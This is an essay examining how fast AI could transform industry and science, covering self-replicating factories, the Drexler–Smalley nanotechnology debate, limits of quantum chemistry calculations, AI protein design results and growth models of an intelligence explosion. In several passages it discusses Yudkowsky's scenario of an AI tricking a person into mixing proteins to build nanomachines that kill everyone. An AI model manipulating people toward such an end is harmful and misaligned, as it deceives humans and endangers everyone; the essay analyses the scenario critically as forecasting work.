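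Bringing the materials down to their physical limit thus makes the system about three times faster, as Vinding would expect. Making it thin and short-lived makes it more than thirty times faster than today's panels, with hardly any improvement in smelter or chemical plant efficiency.

After including the energy needed to build the factories and the delays along the way, Binder estimates a doubling time of about 16 days for this design. His other designs range from about nine to 23 days. The calculation covers only the energy supply and relies on a new kind of solar cell that nobody makes on a large scale. Binder, who developed the design with help from the AI model Claude, warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains, and he thinks they might hold growth back more.

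General-purpose robots need not do most of the work, however. *Toward deep automation*, from Eric Drexler's newsletter AI Prospects, gives the example of a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A chain of 1,000 simple devices, each making one motion, could replace 1,000 general-purpose robots. If each device cost a hundredth as much as a robot and worked ten times as fast, a dollar spent on devices would buy a thousand times as much output. Mass production already works this way, but somebody has to rebuild the chain when the product changes, which would matter a good deal in an economy that kept improving its designs.

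### Why smaller machines copy themselves faster

A robot arm one metre long, with a tip that moves at one metre per second, makes about one stroke a second. An arm a tenth as long with the same tip speed makes about ten. Each of its strokes carries a thousandth as much material, but the arm also contains a thousandth as much, so it can build a copy of itself in a tenth of the time.

Living things roughly follow the same pattern. *The industrial explosion* notes that some bacteria double within hours, fruit flies within days, and rats in about six weeks. It treats days or weeks as the shortest time in which machines able to rebuild a whole economy might double. One reader asked why evolution should have found the shortest possible time, since a cheetah's speed is not the limit for vehicles. The objection is reasonable, but the comparison with animals could also make industrial doubling look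 faster than it would be, because a fruit fly has to copy only itself, while an industrial machine would have to make everything that industry uses.

The essay also extrapolates from the learning curves of existing industries, whose products get cheaper as output grows, and assumes a billion-fold rise in the number of robots. Depending on the curve, robots would end up doubling every few days, every few hours, or in less than a second. Doubling in less than a second is absurd for machines that have to move matter, so at least one of the curves must break down long before a billion-fold increase, and there is little reason to trust the others that far.

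Molecular machines would still need power. Binder argues that if they stored energy overnight and sent it across a country, their batteries and cables would obey the same physics as ours, and doubling would still take weeks. If they did all their work where the sunlight fell, he can't rule out doubling in several days. Duckweed, a floating plant a few millimetres across, doubles in about two days on sunlight, water and dissolved nutrients.

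### Drexler's proposal and Smalley's objections

Drexler proposed machines that build things molecule by molecule in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and react when they collide in the right way. Drexler's machines would hold a reactive molecule in a vacuum and press it against a chosen spot, so that a bond formed there and nowhere else. The machines could build stiff materials such as diamond with hardly any flaws. He calculated that a desktop factory weighing about a kilogram could make its own weight in products, including machinery, in about an hour.

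Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, criticized the idea in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that the atoms around a new bond also move during a reaction, so a machine that controlled the reaction would have to control all of them. He said there isn't room for that many manipulators, because their fingers are made of atoms too, and called this the problem of fat fingers. He also argued that the fingers would be sticky, because an atom that bonds to a manipulator strongly enough to be carried may not come off.

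Smalley also calculated that a single assembler would be too slow to be useful by itself. At a billion atoms a second, it would need about 1.6 million years to build one gram of diamond. Assemblers would first have to build more assemblers before they could make anything large.

Drexler and several colleagues answered that his design had no such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines inside living cells, already bring molecules together in the right position without gripping every atom. *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange of letters between Drexler and Smalley in December 2003. Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry but pointed out that they do it in water. He argued that machines that worked like enzymes could not make steel or silicon chips, and asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water. Drexler replied that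 they would work in a vacuum, using mechanical positioning instead of a liquid to bring molecules together.

Neither man won the argument. Smalley showed that Drexler couldn't use enzymes as proof that his own very different chemistry would work. But the fingers Smalley objected to were not part of Drexler's design, and his objection doesn't rule out other ways of moving atoms.

In 2006 the US National Academies reviewed the subject at the request of Congress. The reviewers wrote that people could do theoretical calculations about such systems but could not yet reliably predict their range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency. They recommended funding experiments that would connect the theory to the laboratory.

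Bacteria show that molecular machines can copy themselves. An *E. coli* cell can do so in about 20 minutes in a rich broth that supplies ready-made building blocks, or in about an hour with just sugar and a few salts. The molecules inside cells can also be fast. If Anyone Builds It's *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* gives the example of kinesin, a protein that carries cargo through a cell by walking along a fibre at up to 200 steps a second. Each step covers only eight nanometres, so kinesin travels less than two thousandths of a millimetre per second. That distance is many times its own length, but the parts in Drexler's designs move far faster.

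Bacteria don't prove that his designs would work. They are soft, they work in water, and they rely on random motion to bring most of their parts together. None of them makes diamond or builds arbitrary structures on instructions from an outside computer. Bacteria are better evidence for the early steps of Yudkowsky's story, which use proteins, than for the "diamondoid bacteria" at the end. Whether anyone could work out the steps in between by calculation is a separate question.

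### Atom-by-atom construction in 2026

Physicists have moved single atoms since 1989, when Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Xenon barely sticks to anything, so they were able to arrange the atoms but not bond them together. Drexler's proposal depends on making and breaking strong chemical bonds at chosen places, and CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has recently reported doing so with carbon.

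Its researchers use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally holds a sharp needle just above a flat sample and measures the tiny electric current between them. They reverse the arrangement, using tools on the flat sample to alter the needle. Somewhereville's *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026), on a co-author's website, describes a silicon needle with hydrogen atoms on its surface and a flat sample carrying scattered tall molecules, which serve as the tools. The operators line up one hydrogen atom on the needle with one of these molecules and bring the two together until they react, which removes that atom and leaves its neighbours in place.

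In a paper dated 27 May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) reported that they had since built carbon structures on hydrogen-covered silicon. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, which summarises the company's results, reports that the researchers have removed chosen hydrogen and silicon atoms, placed carbon fragments in chosen positions, and joined carbon to carbon by repeating the operation. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who spent more than two decades on the theory of tools for this kind of work, co-wrote the paper.

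The results count against the strongest form of Smalley's objections. A single tool molecule can carry a carbon fragment to a chosen site and release it, without water or many manipulators crowding the site. The results don't show that this works for most other materials or that it can be done quickly. Future Timeline (2026) reports that the team built the carbon structures at 4 kelvin (−269°C) and that other scientists have not yet reviewed the paper. *Teaching Atoms to Bond* adds that the researchers also removed atoms at 77 kelvin, and that manufacturing at room temperature would need new tools and much higher output.

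Forty years passed between Drexler's book and these experiments. A superintelligence might have taken less time, but the experiments are still very far from his desktop factory. A single microscope placing one atom per second would need about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years to build a gram of diamond, which is more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. Faster microscopes, and more of them, would shorten this, but building anything on Drexler's scale would require tools that make more tools, as bacteria make more bacteria.

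## Could an AI design new technology from known laws without slow experiments?

In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind "the whole of chemistry" were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that applying them exactly leads to equations "much too complicated to be soluble". An AI designing a better catalyst, or the tools for Drexler's factory, still can't solve those equations exactly for anything much larger than a small molecule. It has to approximate, then either trust the approximation or test it in a laboratory.

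Approximations are already good enough to replace much laboratory work, and AI is improving them. Some laboratory work is still necessary, and part of it takes days or years however clever the experimenter is.

### Why nobody can solve the equations exactly

An orbital is a state that an electron in a molecule can occupy. In the simplest description, each orbital is either empty or full, so three orbitals have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible arrangements. In quantum mechanics, the electrons can be in a blend of all eight, and an exact description needs a separate number for each. For n orbitals, it needs 2ⁿ numbers, which is about 10¹⁵ for 50 orbitals and 10³⁰ for 100.

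An exact description of electrons in 100 orbitals can need a number for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to fill them. At 100 bits per number and one bit per atom, storing those numbers would take about 6,000 tonnes of silicon. Knowing how many electrons there are hardly helps, because 50 electrons can fill 100 orbitals in about 10²⁹ ways. For 200 orbitals, the description would need more numbers than the Earth has atoms. A computer with a million times as much memory could handle only 20 more orbitals, because each added orbital doubles the memory needed and 2²⁰ is about a million.

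### The standard approximation

The exact description contains far more than a chemist wants to know, which is often just the energy. Density functional theory (DFT) therefore works with the electron density ρ(r), the average concentration of electrons at each point r. In the 1960s physicists proved that the lowest possible energy of a molecule depends only on this density:

E = the minimum over all ρ of { ∫ V(r) ρ(r) dr + F[ρ] }

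V is the pull of the atomic nuclei, which differs from molecule to molecule. F covers the electrons' motion and mutual repulsion, and is the same for every molecule. The computer tries different densities and keeps the one with the lowest energy. With the usual approximations to F, doubling the number of electrons multiplies the work by about eight. In the exact method, doubling the number of orbitals squares the quantity of numbers needed.

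DFT would be exact if anyone had a usable formula for F. One part of F, the exchange-correlation energy, remains unknown, and researchers have proposed hundreds of approximations. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, describe one called Skala, in which a neural network learns the missing part. They trained it on about 400,000 energy differences from slower, more accurate calculations, so the network improved without new experiments.

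Skala's average error on a standard set of chemical tests is 2.8 kilocalories per mole, lower than the errors of the leading formulas of its main rival type. Reliable predictions about reactions need an error below about 1. The speed of a reaction depends exponentially on its energy barrier, so at room temperature an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in the barrier changes the predicted speed about fivefold, and an error of 2.8 about a hundredfold. Partly because of such errors, as Luise and colleagues note, computer searches for new molecules often send too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail.

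DFT is least accurate when each electron's behaviour depends strongly on where the others are, which physicists call strong correlation. Strong correlation is common in compounds of metals such as iron, including many catalysts. Sargsyan and Hsu (2026), in *Position*, call the problem largely unsolved after decades of work. The method known as the gold standard of quantum chemistry also performs poorly in these cases, and doubling the number of electrons multiplies the computation it needs by 128.

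Sargsyan and Hsu argue that chemists have got about as far as they can by inventing formulas, and that machine learning should take over. They cite a 2017 analysis of 128 DFT formulas. The energies these formulas predicted kept getting more accurate, but after about 2000 the electron densities they predicted got less accurate, which suggests that some newer formulas get the right energy for the wrong reason. The result applies most directly to single atoms, so it may be weaker evidence about molecules.

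### What the hardness proofs show

There is also a mathematical argument that no efficient formula for F exists. Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, showed how to encode any problem from a class called QMA in a model of electrons hopping on a grid, by choosing the magnetic field at each grid point. A quantum computer can quickly check a proposed solution to a QMA problem, but computer scientists believe that even a quantum computer can't always find one quickly. An efficient and accurate formula for F would let an ordinary computer solve all of these problems quickly, so it almost certainly doesn't exist.

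The proof still allows many useful approximations, because it requires F to work for every system, including ones built to be difficult, and to a precision that tightens as the system grows. Schuch and Verstraete note that much lower accuracy is typically enough, and that DFT is highly successful in practice.

*Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021) proves a similar result for electrons without the specially chosen magnetic fields, but leaves open whether F is still hard to compute for the densities of real molecules in their lowest-energy state. *Complexity of the Guided Local Hamiltonian Problem* (2022) points out that chemists often start with a rough solution, which could make the task easier.

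Proofs of this kind concern the worst case. *Quantum Chemistry in the Age of Quantum Computing* (2018) notes that chemists regularly solve problems with the Hartree-Fock method, an older approximation, even though its worst case is as hard as many notoriously difficult problems. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) compares a worst-case proof to knowing that a wall exists but not how far away it is.

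Physics gives another reason to expect that many useful materials are not the hardest cases to compute. A quantum computer could simulate a cooling material without an exponential slowdown, so if the material settles into its lowest-energy state within an hour in a laboratory, a quantum computer could find that state too. Glass never fully settles, so finding its lowest-energy state might be too hard even for a quantum computer. The same reasoning doesn't guarantee that ordinary computers can find these states, and today's quantum computers are too small and error-prone for most useful molecules.

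### How much could an AI learn from very little data?

An AI that can't calculate an answer might still infer it from data that people already have. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a superintelligence would need far less data than human scientists do. His essay *That Alien Message* describes a world where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. They stop after six weeks and about four million bits. The bits turn out to be one frame of a film from another universe, and the next frame arrives ten years later.

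By the third frame, the people of this world have worked out much of the physics of the other universe. Much later, they read its inhabitants' physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the experimenters did. They then trick someone there into mixing vials of proteins, as in Yudkowsky's bootstrapping story. All this takes them half a billion years, which is only three days in the other universe.

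Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

Near the Earth's surface, general relativity differs from Newton's theory by about one part in a billion, which is too small for an ordinary webcam to detect. The AI could list general relativity as a possibility, but it would need other data to confirm it. The theoretical limit that Yudkowsky appeals to also assumes infinite computing power, enough to simulate every possible universe with simple laws. He calls this a formalism, so it doesn't show what a real machine could compute.

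The part of the story about the physics papers is more realistic, since a real AI would start with millions of scientific papers, and human scientists have surely missed things in them. But the papers contain only what somebody has measured, and the laws of physics don't specify which proteins a liver cell contains or how a particular batch of steel will crack.

### The test case of band gaps

The computational physicist who writes as titotal thinks the hard part for an AI is using the known laws. Titotal's test case is the band gap, the range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. The gap largely determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. Titotal asks how long it would take to calculate the gap of any unfamiliar material to within 1%.

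DFT with its simplest approximation, called LDA, often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two. A family of methods called GW is much more accurate but slower. If LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer, titotal's estimates run roughly as follows:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

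A machine with a million times as many processors could cut 19,000 years to about a week, if it could divide the work perfectly. That is a much larger gain than 20 more orbitals. But the extra speed wouldn't make the answer accurate. In the results titotal cites, even careful GW calculations were off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Titotal concludes that no current method can guarantee accuracy within 1%.

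A larger test supports this. Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, set out to test GW methods on 472 materials. The more advanced methods needed so much computing time that the team restricted them to crystals whose repeating unit has at most six atoms, and they still used several million processor-hours. The best method gave results for 101 materials, with an average error in the band gap of about 0.3 electronvolts. An LED with a band gap of 2.7 electronvolts glows blue and one with a gap of 2.4 glows green, so an error of that size could give a designer the wrong colour.

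Even so, the calculations were good enough to expose doubtful measurements, which can keep a laboratory from relying on a bad number. One experiment had put the gap of barium oxide at 4.8 electronvolts, but Großmann and colleagues calculated 4.07. Two older experiments had found values close to 4.07, and the sample that gave 4.8 showed signs of contamination. For beryllium selenide, the dataset listed 5.5, but they calculated 3.98, and a later X-ray measurement had found 3.8.

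Titotal's other objection is that even a perfect calculation requires an accurate description of the material. A real block of silicon contains impurities that nobody has listed. For a perfect crystal of copper sulfide, for example, both simple and advanced calculations give no band gap, but experiments measure one of 1.1 to 1.2 electronvolts. Real samples have disordered atoms and depart from the ideal ratio of copper to sulfur, which makes the measured gap hard to calculate.

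Titotal applies the same reasoning to Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI kills everyone. An AI could probably persuade someone to mix the vials, but titotal guesses that it could not design proteins that build a working nanofactory within the first few tries. The band gap example doesn't show whether this guess is right, because calculating a band gap and designing such proteins may differ greatly in difficulty.

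### Approximations and easier designs

The essayist Gwern had already answered a more general version of this objection in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Ramez Naam had argued that many real-world problems get exponentially harder as they grow, so AI would hit diminishing returns. Gwern replied that worst-case difficulty rarely stops anyone from getting a useful result.

His best example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. In the worst case it is intractable for large numbers of cities. Yet researchers have found the shortest route for one set of 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

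The error in an approximate answer is harder to judge for molecules than for routes. Anyone can add up the length of a proposed route, and mathematicians can prove a lower limit on the length of any route, so they know how far the proposal could be from the shortest. A chemist with an approximate energy for a new catalyst usually has no such guarantee, and needs a better calculation or an experiment to find out how far off it is.

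Gwern also suggests changing the problem. Engineers who can't build a robot that sees as well as a person can paint white lines on the warehouse floor for it to follow. Similarly, an AI could restrict itself to designs that are easy to simulate. If it can predict the strength of a chemical bond only to within 5%, it can apply 10% more force than the estimate requires. Human engineers routinely leave such margins, so they can build a bridge that stands without predicting the exact load at which it would collapse.

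Titotal's demand for 1% accuracy on any material is therefore stricter than most designers need. But the designs an AI needs may be hard to simulate. Strong correlation between electrons makes calculations unreliable for many metal catalysts, and a designer who avoided these catalysts would give up some of the most useful chemistry.

### AlphaFold

Protein folding was one of Naam's examples of an exponentially difficult problem. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since made accurate predictions of protein shapes routine, without simulating how a protein folds. Sargsyan and Hsu describe the program as storing what it has learned in about 93 million adjustable numbers, which replace a calculation too large to run.

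AlphaFold learned from protein structures that researchers had spent decades measuring in laboratories, mostly by growing crystals and X-raying them. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, had released these structures by April 2018. Later analysis attributes much of AlphaFold's success to the archive already containing nearly all the basic shapes of the separate folding units in natural proteins.

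AlphaFold shows that worst-case difficulty doesn't make a problem hopeless, and that an AI can get far more out of old experiments than people did. It doesn't show that an AI can do without experiments. Chemists could do the same wherever a large and varied set of measurements exists, or where accurate calculations can replace measurements, as with Skala. No such measurements exist for self-assembling nanofactories, because nobody has built one.

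### What AI has done in laboratories

Recent work on protein design gives some idea of how often an AI's designs succeed on the first try. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* (August 2026), two Claude models working with little human help designed binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target molecule, for 15 targets. Laboratories then made and tested the proteins.

According to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*, 26.7% of one model's protein binder designs and 22.6% of the other's worked, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical project. The rate rose to 35.1% when the AI tackled each target separately. For most targets, the AI did better than design contest entrants. It had access to their entries in four of the six contests, though the researchers told it not to use them. The results are Anthropic's own, and many of the targets were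 already well studied.

Anthropic reports that success rates varied widely around the average, from 90% for some targets to 0% for others. The AI presumably would not have submitted designs it knew would fail, so it still needed laboratory tests to identify them.

Enzymes are harder to design because they have to drive a chemical reaction as well as stick to something. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Enzymes* describes a project in which researchers used a program to discard designs that lacked a particular bond between two parts of the enzyme. This check made the designs four times as successful, but only 5.2% of them showed any catalytic activity.

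Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a Copenhagen group said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, much of the evidence came from ordinary laboratory work, and the episode is weak evidence on whether an AI could do without such work.

Robots can do some of the slow work, but running experiments quickly doesn't always settle what they produced. In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Its targets came from DFT calculations, which had predicted crystals in which each kind of atom has its own place. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the lab had found no new materials. They thought about two-thirds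 of the claimed successes were probably known materials in which different atoms share the same places at random. The A-Lab's team defended the work as a demonstration of what such a laboratory could do.

AI has moved faster in fields such as mathematics, where testing a result doesn't require making anything or waiting for cells to grow. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it has not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that those without Lean proofs could contain errors.

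Some theoretical physics is similar. In February 2026, OpenAI and several physicists reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model had found a general formula for certain collisions between gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. The physicists had first worked out simple cases by hand. The formula follows from a theory that physicists already accept, so they could check it mathematically.

### Which delays can thought shorten?

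An experiment takes time to choose, set up, run and analyse, and AI already helps with the analysis. In a test described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Claude analysed a chemical sample in less than 25 minutes and put its purity at 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, but a chemist needs only 30 minutes to an hour for the same analysis, so most of the four days must have been spent on other things, such as waiting and further measurements. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes a plan for AI agents to take over some of the work beyond analysis, including coordination between teams.

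Suppose one round of an experiment takes people ten days, with three for planning and analysis and seven for growing cells. An AI that thought instantly would cut the round to seven days, making it only about 1.4 times as fast. If the AI also made better choices and needed one round where people need ten, the project would take seven days instead of 100.

Good design can greatly reduce the number of rounds. If exactly one of 1,024 chemicals kills a certain bacterium, testing them one after another could take 1,023 tests. Instead, a researcher could give each chemical a different ten-digit binary number and make ten mixtures. The first would contain every chemical whose first digit is 1, the second every chemical whose second digit is 1, and so on. The mixtures that kill the bacterium show which digits of the right chemical's number are 1, and the rest are 0. All ten tests can run on the same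 day. This works only if the chemicals don't interfere with each other, but it needs no new equipment.

An AI can also make up for unreliable designs by testing many at once. Suppose a molecular machine needs ten different parts, and each design has a 26.7% chance of working, as in Anthropic's test. With one design per part, the chance that all ten work is about one in half a million. With 20 designs per part, the chance of getting at least one working design for every part is about 98%, and the laboratory can still test all 200 designs in one round. This estimate is optimistic because it treats every part as equally easy to design, whereas Anthropic's models failed completely on some targets. Getting the parts to work together would then take more rounds.

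Other delays depend on the thing being studied or made. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day, so growing a billion of them from one takes about a month. *E. coli* can do it in ten hours. An AI could use the bacteria to produce a protein, but to learn how human cells respond to a drug, it would have to wait for the human cells. Manufacturing has similar limits, because a cutting tool that moves too fast overheats and a large casting needs time to cool. A second factory would double the number of parts but wouldn't deliver the first one any sooner.

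Detecting rare events takes either a long time or a lot of money. A drug trial needs about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of detecting a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000. Recruiting them all at once makes the trial shorter, but it must still run for five years if the side effect takes that long to appear. Engineers can sometimes age a part faster by heating it, provided they know that heat causes the same damage as time.

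Abdullahi, in *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, says laboratory validation separates a convincing AI result from a viable discovery. In Yudkowsky's 2008 story, the AI does its laboratory work by ordering molecules from labs that mail them back within 72 hours. If it needed ten rounds to get the first machine working, that step alone would take a month, four times as long as he guessed for the whole plan, though a human team would probably need years.

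## How do physical limits and harder-to-find ideas change the speed of an intelligence explosion?

As in the sceptical argument, a self-improving AI would find discoveries harder to make over time, and physical limits would eventually stop its improvement. But each improvement would also make it a better researcher, so the speed of an intelligence explosion depends on whether that gain outweighs the growing difficulty.

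If AI improves at research faster than new ideas get harder to find, progress accelerates, and a high physical limit takes hardly any longer to reach than a low one. Otherwise, progress slows down long before it reaches a physical limit. Measurements from 2026 suggest that AI research is near the boundary between these two cases, probably still on the slow side.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed a standard equation for technological progress in 1995:

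Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, Ȧ is the rate at which it rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β measures the strength of the fishing-out effect. If β is 0.5 and technology has improved 100-fold, the same number of researchers improve it at a tenth of the original percentage rate.

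With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero makes percentage growth slow down. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how AI could change this. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and C the computing power that a company devotes to AI research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

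Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, growth is exponential when the exponent of A equals 1, and faster than exponential only if λ exceeds β. Harder-to-find ideas would therefore rule out an explosion only if they got harder to find faster than the growing AI workforce could make up for.

Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Others write the condition as λ/β > 1, and some use r for that ratio. Both versions exceed 1 in the same cases, but with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, Ord's r is 1.1 and the ratio is 1.2.

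The equation describes AI researchers who grow in number but not in intelligence. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. That is reasonable if the additional researchers have everything else they need, but the equation may overstate their progress if, for example, they have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

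### When the height of the ceiling matters

Suppose that computing power stays constant, A starts at 1, and A initially grows at a rate of ln 2 a year, which would double it every year if the rate never changed. Adding up the time needed for each small gain gives the time to reach a ceiling A*:

t = (A*^(1−r) − 1) / ((1 − r) ln 2)

Here r is Ord's exponent. When r is exactly 1, the time is simply the number of doublings.

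| Exponent | Ceiling of 10³ | Ceiling of 10⁶ | Ceiling of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 22 years | 107 years | 1,805 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 1.1 | 7.2 years | 10.8 years | 13.5 years |
| 1.5 | 2.8 years | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |

Davidson and colleagues guessed that AI software could become about 10¹² times as efficient. If the true figure were only 10⁶, progress would end about 1,700 years earlier with an exponent of 0.8, and one day earlier with an exponent of 1.5. In either case, the final AI would be far less capable, but the lower ceiling would give people almost no extra time to prepare.

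With an exponent of 1.5, the equation predicts infinite efficiency after about 2.9 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this literally. He expects growth to follow such a curve for a while and then level off, as a population does when food runs short. The table leaves out this levelling-off, so the last part of the growth would take somewhat longer than it shows.

### What could stop the climb

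An intelligence explosion might end before it reaches the limits of intelligence, though people sometimes assume it wouldn't. Even at those limits, Ord points out, a perfect reasoner would still need experiments, would lose games stacked against it, and would fail to predict chaotic systems. Its resources would also be limited. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and even an AI that expanded in every direction could gain resources only in proportion to the cube of the time elapsed.

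Most of the other ceilings on Ord's list are lower and less permanent. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible software. Training data may lack skills that nobody has put into words. The first self-improving AI may have a flaw that stops it before it reaches any of these ceilings.

An intelligence explosion that stopped at the limit of silicon or of neural networks could start again once somebody found a better kind of chip or program. Two explosions that began with different AIs could also end at different levels of capability. An estimate of what physics allows is therefore of little use for predicting how capable an AI would be when its first burst of improvement ended.

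### The shortest possible round

Progress is continuous in the growth equation, but AI systems improve in rounds. Researchers have an idea, test it, train a new system and use that system for the next round. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, developing a better way to train the model takes months, and replacing the machines that print computer chips takes decades.

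In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs doing the research that makes computers faster. Each time computers doubled in speed, the AIs would too, so the next doubling would take half as long. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

Suppose that no round can take less than a month, perhaps because training a new system takes that long. The first five doublings still take just under four years. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later one. Computers become a million times faster after 5.1 years and a trillion times faster after 6.8. Without the one-month minimum, they would have reached both levels within four years. The higher ceiling now takes 20 months longer to reach than the lower one, so the height of the ceiling matters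 again.

Ord proves that growth towards infinity in a finite time requires infinitely many rounds of self-improvement within that time. The rounds would therefore have to shrink towards zero length, which he considers very unlikely. Once they stop shrinking, he expects growth to become a fast exponential and eventually level off at some ceiling.

This conclusion depends on each round improving the AI by about the same percentage. If rounds always last a month but the improvement per round follows the growth equation with an exponent of 1.5, efficiency passes 10⁶ in month 43 and 10¹² in month 45, so the minimum round length makes little difference to the timing. But the last of those rounds would have to make the software about 7,000 times as efficient in a month, which looks less plausible than Ord's assumption of a steady percentage.

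The process could still be fast after a return to exponential growth, since one doubling a month multiplies efficiency by 4,096 in a year. Ord adds that AI could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the growth curve, because society would have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

### Do ideas get harder too fast?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He doubts that it could then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One of his main reasons is that ideas get harder to find, which is known as the fishing-out effect. He argues that this difficulty comes from the problem itself, whoever is working on it, so replacing human researchers with AI won't help. His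 leading example is the computer chip.

The growth equation already includes this effect, so its size is what matters. When technology grows at a steady percentage rate, the rise in research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. Dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of effort therefore gives an estimate of λ/β.

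Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use this method for AI. Their lead author works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They take an estimate that AI algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and assume that research effort also tripled each year. The same method works for the chips and crops that Bloom and colleagues studied:

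| What improved | Improvement | Growth in research effort | Estimated λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields of major US crops, 1969–2009 | 1.8-fold | 6-fold to 24-fold | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| AI algorithms, per year | 3-fold | 3-fold | 1 |
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 3 million-fold | 18-fold | 5 |

Thorstad's example of the computer chip supports the case for an intelligence explosion. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of chip researchers, research effort would have risen three million-fold, far more than the 18-fold rise that kept progress steady. Crops would have been a better example for him, because improvements in wheat would still slow down even if better wheat could do research on wheat.

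The estimate for AI algorithms falls on the boundary, so small errors in either growth rate would change the answer. The method also assumes that AI can supply every kind of research effort. In the chip industry, much of that effort was spending on laboratories and equipment, which more researchers could not have replaced.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in the ratings of chess and Go programs. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold in fifty years, but it seems absurd to call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

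Ord gives a good answer to the chess example by pointing out that Elo ratings, the usual measure of a player's strength, are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a program whose rating rises steadily is improving exponentially when measured by its odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one. The growth equation avoids this problem by measuring efficiency, but it leaves open how much more a million copies of an AI could accomplish than a thousand copies could. Thorstad's doubts about that are still partly justified.

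He warns against projecting rapid growth too far, citing a 1960 model in which the world's population approached infinity by 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion. Growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, which the model had left out, not because the planet ran out of room. A factor missing from today's models could likewise stop an intelligence explosion well below its physical limits.

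### When one step holds up the rest

Thorstad's other main objection is about bottlenecks. He credits one version to the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who in 2017 modelled the effect of AI on economic growth. Suppose a program spends nine-tenths of its time on steps that an AI can speed up and one-tenth on a step that it can't. Even if the AI cuts the nine-tenths to nothing, the program runs only ten times as fast.

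Aghion, Jones and Jones also argued that fully automated researchers might still run out of good ideas to find, and that growth may depend less on what improves quickly than on what is essential but hard to improve. If natural laws fix the pace of an essential process, faster computers cannot speed it up, and it eventually limits growth.

Cunningham and colleagues show how such limits could produce a "growth spurt", a period of acceleration that ends early. A chip running at 50% of its possible efficiency can at most double its efficiency, no matter how good the AI writing its software is. Progress could accelerate while the AI worked through many such small gains, then slow down unless the AI also learned to improve the parts with more room for improvement.

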